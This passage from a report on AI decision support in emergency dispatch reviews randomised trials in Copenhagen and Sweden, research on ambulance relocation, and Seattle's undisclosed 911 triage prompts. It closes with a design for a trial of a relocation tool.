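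A dispatcher with a relocation tool might gain standing in the same way, but there are two obstacles. The first is that she needs influence with crews, who may only want to stay where they are, whereas the Dutch intelligence officers gained influence with managers, who wanted an explanation. The 911 dispatchers who persuaded police officers did it through the officers' colleagues. The second obstacle is that crews depend less on her to explain the tool, because anyone can follow the coverage rule with a little patience. If the reason for a move appears on the crew's own screen, they don't need her to interpret it.

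### What carries over to ambulance and fire crews

The crime results don't carry over to ambulances, because relocating an ambulance can shorten response times even though it doesn't prevent medical emergencies. Crews should also be less angry about missed calls than police officers were, because a relocated ambulance, or a fire engine sent to cover another station, can still take emergencies. Crews might react more like the Philadelphia officers if a service held them in reserve while colleagues worked through a queue of calls.

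Compliance is easier to define for ambulance and fire crews than for police officers. Crews have to reach a particular place and remain available, but an officer can follow a patrol map exactly without doing anything useful in the assigned area.

The decline in Shreveport applies more readily to dispatch. Effort fell after three months for ordinary reasons such as leave, illness and better-paid or more pleasant alternatives, so a short trial of a relocation tool could overstate how well crews will comply a year later. The dependence on local commanders probably carries over too. A dispatcher can pass on every recommended move, but if a station manager lets crews leave late, the software's predicted arrival times will be wrong.

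## Testing whether recommendations improve dispatch

A test that counts only late arrivals can't show why a relocation tool failed. Dispatchers or crews may not have followed the recommendations, the recommendations may have been poor, or a few minutes may have made no difference to the patients who got help sooner. A service therefore has to separately measure how good the advice is, how often dispatchers follow it, how often crews follow it, and how it affects patients and staff.

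A compliance figure means little without a comparison. If dispatchers carry out 80% of the recommended moves but would have made 75% of the same moves unaided, the tool has changed only five decisions in every hundred. Estimating the unaided rate requires a comparison group in which the software calculates recommendations but doesn't show them to dispatchers.

Two randomised trials have tested whether recommendations improve dispatch. Lee and colleagues found no others when they searched for research on AI in call-taking and dispatch published since 2021. Neither trial concerns relocation or measures whether field crews follow instructions, but both show that good predictions may do little to improve decisions.

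### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

The person answering an emergency call can tell the caller how to give chest compressions only after recognising that someone's heart has stopped. In Copenhagen, where medical dispatchers themselves question callers, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that listens to each call. The software recalculates the probability of a cardiac arrest every second and alerts the dispatcher when it passes a threshold.

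Only calls that triggered an alert entered the trial. The software showed dispatchers the alert in a random half of these calls and hid it in the rest. The researchers randomised 5,242 calls between September 2018 and December 2019 but later removed 4,588, nearly all because the patient had not had a cardiac arrest. In the remaining 654 calls, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests with the alert (93.1%) and 304 of 336 without it (90.5%).

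The paper gives a p-value of 0.15, meaning that if alerts made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 15% of the time. A standard calculation from the counts gives about 0.23. The paper also swaps the two groups' counts in one sentence, assigning 304 calls to the alert group and 296 to the comparison group, and a table lists 296 of 318 as 93.7% instead of 93.1%. These errors don't change the conclusion that the difference could easily be due to chance.

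The alerts may still have helped, since the counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about two percentage points in recognition to a gain of about seven. Blomberg and colleagues planned for a difference of ten points, based on how far the software had outperformed dispatchers in an earlier study. But dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests in the trial, so even perfect compliance could have added only 9.5 points.

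That ceiling was so low because of how calls entered the trial. The software detected 85.0% of all 1,110 arrests in the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%, but dispatchers also recognised most of the arrests that the software detected. Of the 654 arrests in the trial, dispatchers missed 54, of which 32 were in the group without alerts and 22 in the group with them.

Dispatchers had good reason to be sceptical of the software's alerts, because most were false alarms. The software wrongly flagged only 2.6% of the roughly 168,000 calls without a cardiac arrest, but that still produced about 4,370 false alarms. It made about 940 correct alerts, so only 17.8% of its alerts were right. When dispatchers suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time. For half of its alerts to be right, the software would have to catch as many arrests as before while wrongly flagging only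 about 0.6% of the other calls.

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts and that more training might have helped. For recognition, this explanation can apply to only 22 of the 318 calls, since dispatchers identified the arrest in the others. It fits the timing better, because the alert seems to have led almost no dispatchers to recognise the arrest sooner. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared, compared with 22 seconds after the hidden alert would have appeared in the other group.

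Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised the 54 missed arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra responses for each additional arrest recognised. Many services would accept this for a condition that kills within minutes, but a service already short of ambulances might not.

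The trial's servers were too small for the work, and the software missed a quarter of all calls. The researchers did not register the trial publicly until August 2019, eleven months after it began. Dispatchers saw alerts on some calls and not on others, so they may have learned from the software and done better on the calls without alerts, which would hide part of any benefit.

### Ranking waiting patients in Sweden

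Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested advice on which of several waiting patients should get the next free ambulance, a choice Swedish dispatchers find hard. The trial, called MADLAD, took place in Uppsala and Västmanland, two regions with about half a million people and 32 ambulances at peak hours.

It covered adults with priority 2A or 2B, who need an ambulance but not lights and sirens. When an ambulance came free and at least two of them were waiting, the procedure was as follows:

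1. The dispatcher left out situations that something other than medical risk would decide, such as distance or a patient lying outdoors in the cold.
2. She selected the remaining patients on her screen and pressed a button.
3. The server calculated a risk score for each patient and randomly decided whether to show the result. If it did, the screen marked the patient with the highest score, in red when the model was confident and in orange when it wasn't.
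4. In both groups, she talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and then sent the ambulance.

The model combined a series of decision trees, as Philadelphia's crime software did. Its 2,367 inputs included answers to the nurses' questions and common words in their notes. It predicted four outcomes: abnormal findings when the crew first examined the patient, a drive to hospital with lights and sirens, treatment by the crew, and either hospital admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days. The overall score weighted these predictions 4:2:1:1.

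The researchers judged the decisions using NEWS 2, a standard score based on vital signs such as pulse and breathing, which the crew measured on arrival. A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to a patient whose score was the highest or tied for highest. Picking patients at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time.

In the 1,245 situations analysed, the ambulance went to the sickest patient 68.3% of the time when risk scores were visible and 62.5% of the time when they were not, or about one more correct decision in every 17. Spangler and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63), meaning that the odds of a correct decision were 28% higher with visible scores. The interval's lower end is 1.00, which would mean no effect, so the result only just reaches statistical significance.

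The result is also fragile. The team had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped early because one member needed the results for a doctoral thesis. Some vital signs were missing, so they filled the gaps with a statistical method that involves random draws. They report that changing the starting number for those draws can change whether the result is statistically significant. Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias, compared with "some concerns" for the Copenhagen trial.

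Dispatchers seem to have pressed the button again when the screen showed no score, which may have biased the results. The team had expected this and wrote code to keep the same patients in the same group, but they still had to discard 350 comparisons in which nobody sent an ambulance before the next attempt. Of these, 200 had started in the group without scores. This complicates the statistics, but it also suggests that some dispatchers wanted the advice, which is better evidence of trust than a favourable questionnaire answer.

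### What dispatchers did with the risk scores

Dispatchers who saw the scores sent the ambulance to the model's top-ranked patient in 80.9% of situations. Those who couldn't see the scores chose that patient in 54.0%. The scores therefore changed the decision in roughly a quarter of situations, far fewer than a reader would infer from the 80.9% alone.

The colours made almost no difference to how often dispatchers followed the model. They followed it in 81.7% of situations when its confidence was high and 80.3% when it wasn't. The colours were worth paying attention to, because the model's first choice was the sickest patient in 78.5% of the high-confidence situations and 67.4% of the others.

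Spangler and colleagues also estimated that if dispatchers had always followed the model, the sickest patient would have come first in 72.2% of situations (odds ratio 1.56, interval 1.21 to 2.00). Overriding the model therefore seems to have replaced correct decisions with wrong ones more often than the reverse. But the team added this analysis after planning the trial, and NEWS 2 covers only part of what a nurse considers. A patient who is in severe pain, or alone and frightened, may have normal vital signs.

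Another of their estimates is more useful for setting an override rule. If dispatchers had followed the model only when its confidence was high and made their own choices otherwise, 71.8% of decisions would have been correct, almost as many as if they had always followed it. A service could therefore let dispatchers judge the uncertain cases with very little loss of accuracy, provided it can get them to notice which cases are uncertain.

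The scores may have saved time. The median time between pressing the button and sending an ambulance was 96 seconds with the scores and 202 seconds without them. Patients chosen to go first had waited a median of 29 minutes since their call with the scores and 32 minutes without them. The median wait for all patients was 45 minutes in both groups, which is unsurprising because ranking patients doesn't make more ambulances available. The researchers hadn't planned to analyse these times either.

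Compliance showed no clear change during the trial. The odds of following the model fell by an estimated 2% per month, but chance could explain this. If the fall was real, it would take compliance from 85% to about 69% over the trial's 46 months.

### An alert during a call and a ranking on request

| | Copenhagen | Uppsala and Västmanland |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A warning that appeared during the call | A ranking that the dispatcher asked for |
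| Who weighed it | The dispatcher, while talking to the caller | The dispatcher, with the nurses who took the calls |
| How often the advice was right | 17.8% of alerts | 72.2% of first choices |
| Correct decisions without it | 90.5% | 62.5% |
| Correct decisions with it | 93.1% | 68.3% |

People may well use advice better when they have asked for it and can talk it over with a colleague. A dispatcher who presses a button for advice has a decision to make and is waiting for help with it. An alert in the middle of a call competes with a frightened caller for her attention, and she has learned that such alerts are usually wrong.

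The trials can't prove that discussion makes the recommendations more effective, because they differ in nearly everything else too. In Sweden, dispatchers and nurses talked in both groups, so the benefit came from showing the scores, and nobody tested whether discussion increased it. The Swedish dispatchers also had far more room to improve. A service could test the effect of discussion by showing all dispatchers the same ranking and randomly choosing the situations in which they discuss it.

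Relocation advice is more like the Swedish ranking than an alert, because it compares several options and is rarely as urgent. But the arrows in Flevoland appeared whether or not the dispatcher had asked for them. If too many were pointless, she could learn to ignore them, as dispatchers in Copenhagen may have learned to ignore alerts after false alarms.

### Missing evidence on patients and crews

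Research on relocation itself is weaker. *Dynamic ambulance relocation* (Becker, Kurland and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 studies published from 2012 onwards. Seventeen judged relocation by response time, and none reported what happened to patients. According to the review's results section, two studies tested a method in live use, but its abstract gives the number as one. Some Swedish regions nonetheless relocate ambulances more than 20 times per 1,000 inhabitants, while others never do.

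Response time is a poor substitute for patient outcomes, particularly when researchers report only the average. If relocating ambulances gets them to ten patients with sprained ankles two minutes sooner and to one patient with a cardiac arrest ten minutes later, the average response time improves by nearly a minute, but the cardiac arrest patient may die. Becker and colleagues argue that services should aim to reach as many patients with time-critical conditions as possible "fast enough". In the studies that gave a figure, relocation saved between 44 and 160 seconds on average, but the researchers did not check whether this improved patients' medical outcomes.

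Moving one ambulance can also leave a gap that another has to fill, and so on across the region. Only one of the 21 studies covered such chain effects. Most were about cities, and only two dealt purely with rural areas, where moving one ambulance may leave a whole district without any.

Working conditions get even less attention. One model took account of shifts and night rest, and one study that measured workload found that relocation cut the total working time of all ambulances by about 9% per shift. Crews could still be worse off if they spent the time saved in a parked vehicle. Becker and colleagues note that relocated crews may have no toilet, kitchen or place to rest. In a simulation they reviewed, relocation also increased the distance driven by 8% to 32%.

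The newer review, by Lee and colleagues, covers AI in call-taking and dispatch more broadly and finds similar gaps. Eleven of its 18 studies built a model from past records, but none of the eleven tested the model on independent data from elsewhere. None of them checked calibration either, meaning whether about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk turn out to be ill.

A model can be more accurate overall than call-centre specialists but underestimate urgency more often, which can be dangerous. One model in the review put 60.8% of patients in the correct urgency category, compared with 47.6% for the specialists, and overestimated urgency much less often. But it rated 8.1% of patients as less urgent than they were, compared with 6.7% for the specialists. Its accuracy alone doesn't show whether it is better, because that depends on how much harm the extra underestimates do.

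Lee and colleagues want future trials to measure survival, brain function afterwards, adverse events and dispatchers' workload. They also want services to record every recommendation, override and final decision. The Copenhagen and Swedish trials tested whether staff made better decisions, but not whether more patients survived.

### Seattle's undisclosed prompts

Seattle put dispatch AI into use without telling the public or publishing any test of whether it helped. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the city's fire department began using live prompts from Corti, a Danish company, in December 2023. The software listens to all medical calls and suggests transferring some callers to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance immediately. In May 2026, two months after The Seattle Times began asking, the department confirmed that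 it had not told callers or held a public review. It had no figures showing whether patients were better or worse off.

The department's medical director, Michael Sayre, had credited the prompts with a 50% increase in transfers to the nurse line, which the department later corrected to 32%. The software probably influenced dispatchers in either case, but more transfers are good only if the right callers are being transferred. Sayre had co-authored the Copenhagen trial, published nearly three years before the prompts went live, so he knew that accurate software may not improve results.

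The city can't easily find out what happened to the callers. Its ambulance contractor runs the nurse line, and Beekman (2026), in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*, explains that ambulances ordered by those nurses have been exempt from the city's time standards and tracking since 2022. That year, Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old woman, waited more than ten hours for one. Her estate alleged that she died without receiving care, and the contractor settled the lawsuit in 2026. The live prompts did not exist when Hogan called, but they now steer more callers to the nurse line.

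Seattle also provides rare evidence about variation between dispatchers. Sayre had hoped that the prompts would lead dispatchers to use the nurse line at similar rates, but he told a symposium in 2025 that this hadn't happened. Any figures he gave are not public. Advice could raise the average without reducing the differences. If one dispatcher transfers 10% of callers and another 20%, and both rates rise by 32%, they reach 13.2% and 26.4%, and the gap grows from 10 to 13.2 percentage points. Dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring the prompts, so they can use their own judgement but can also keep their old habits.

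Nobody seems to have surveyed Seattle's callers or dispatchers about trust, so the evidence of damage to trust comes mainly from the reactions of experts and politicians. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Beekman that callers wrongly sent out of the 911 system have a right to know how it happened. In September 2026 a city council committee questioned the fire chief, who stressed that dispatchers remained in control. Officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the software.

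The controversy grew in November, when The Seattle Times reported on the 2019 memo that had warned the department about bias. The city technology officer who wrote it had also recommended planning to share details with the public, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that experts then called for the department to suspend the software until a public evaluation is complete.

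In 2022 the city auditor's office published a review of the fire department's ordinary dispatch software, which recommends what types of unit to send (Garcia (2022), in *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*), but the AI prompts had no comparable review. A favourable evaluation now would have to persuade people who learned about the software from a newspaper. Any evaluation will also be harder to carry out, because every medical call already goes through the software. The evaluators could create a comparison group by hiding the prompts on a random share of calls, as the Copenhagen team did.

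### A trial for a relocation tool

A service can test relocation recommendations by switching the tool on and off for the whole region. It can't randomise single moves, because moving one ambulance changes the best position for all the others. In each pair of weeks, a coin toss would decide which week has recommendations. The service should set the full schedule in advance, so that a dispatcher can't repeat a toss to get the result she prefers. The analysis should leave out the first twelve hours of each week, when ambulances are still where the previous arrangement put them.

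In the weeks without recommendations, dispatchers should keep the same map and follow the service's usual rules for placing ambulances. The software would keep calculating but hide its arrows. This separates the effect of the recommendations from the effect of a better map, which the before-and-after comparison in Flevoland couldn't do.

| What to measure | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Quality of the advice | Blind review of a sample of choices, with and without the tool |
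| Dispatcher compliance | Every recommendation, shown or hidden, with the dispatcher's decision and reason |
| Crew compliance | Time of the order, and vehicle positions until the crew arrives or gets another job |
| Effect on patients | Arrival times by urgency and district, and hospital outcomes |
| Effect on staff | Moves per crew, missed breaks, overtime and surveys |

The trial has to be long. If 5.6% of urgent calls get a late response, as in Flevoland before its trial, and the tool might reduce this to 4%, the service needs about 2,800 urgent calls under each arrangement for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 200 urgent calls a week, covering both arrangements takes 28 weeks. But late arrivals cluster on bad nights, which could double this to about a year. A year-long trial would also cover every season and show whether compliance fades after the first few months, as it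 did among Shreveport's police.

A year is far too short to show an effect on survival in one region. If a region has 150 cardiac arrests a year and the tool raises survival from 10% to 12%, detecting the improvement would take more than 50 years. Services would have to pool their results. In the meantime, each could report how many patients with time-critical conditions its ambulances reached within a set time.

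When a dispatcher overrides a recommendation, she should be able to pick a reason from a short list, such as "shift ending", "road closed" or "crew needs a break", or write her own. Evaluators can measure the tool's effect by comparing how often dispatchers match its recommendations when these are hidden and when they are visible. If individual dispatchers match 45% to 75% of hidden recommendations and 80% to 90% of visible ones, the tool has reduced the variation between dispatchers, and arrival times show whether that was an improvement.

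Vehicle location data can show how soon crews set off. The service might count a crew as compliant if it leaves within five minutes and either reaches the new base or gets another job on the way. In weeks without the tool, dispatchers choose the moves themselves. Comparing similar moves from weeks with and without the tool would show whether crews resist computed ones more, and whether this depends on which dispatcher gives the order. Managers should agree with crews beforehand not to use these records for discipline.

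A crew survey should ask whether the last move made sense, whether the dispatcher shared out moves fairly, and whether the crew got its break. The service should run it before the trial and at the end of several weeks with the tool on and several with it off. Crews should fill it in during paid time, so that the service doesn't hear only from people with a grievance. They should know that a trial is under way but preferably not which weeks have the tool on. The survey can ask them to guess, and if their guesses are no better than chance, their opinion of computers can't have affected their answers much.

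People who neither built nor sell the tool should analyse the results, and a separate group should have the power to stop the trial if waits in any district become dangerously long. The service should publish the plan, including the end date, before the trial starts, so that nobody can end it early to meet a thesis deadline or because that month's figures look good.
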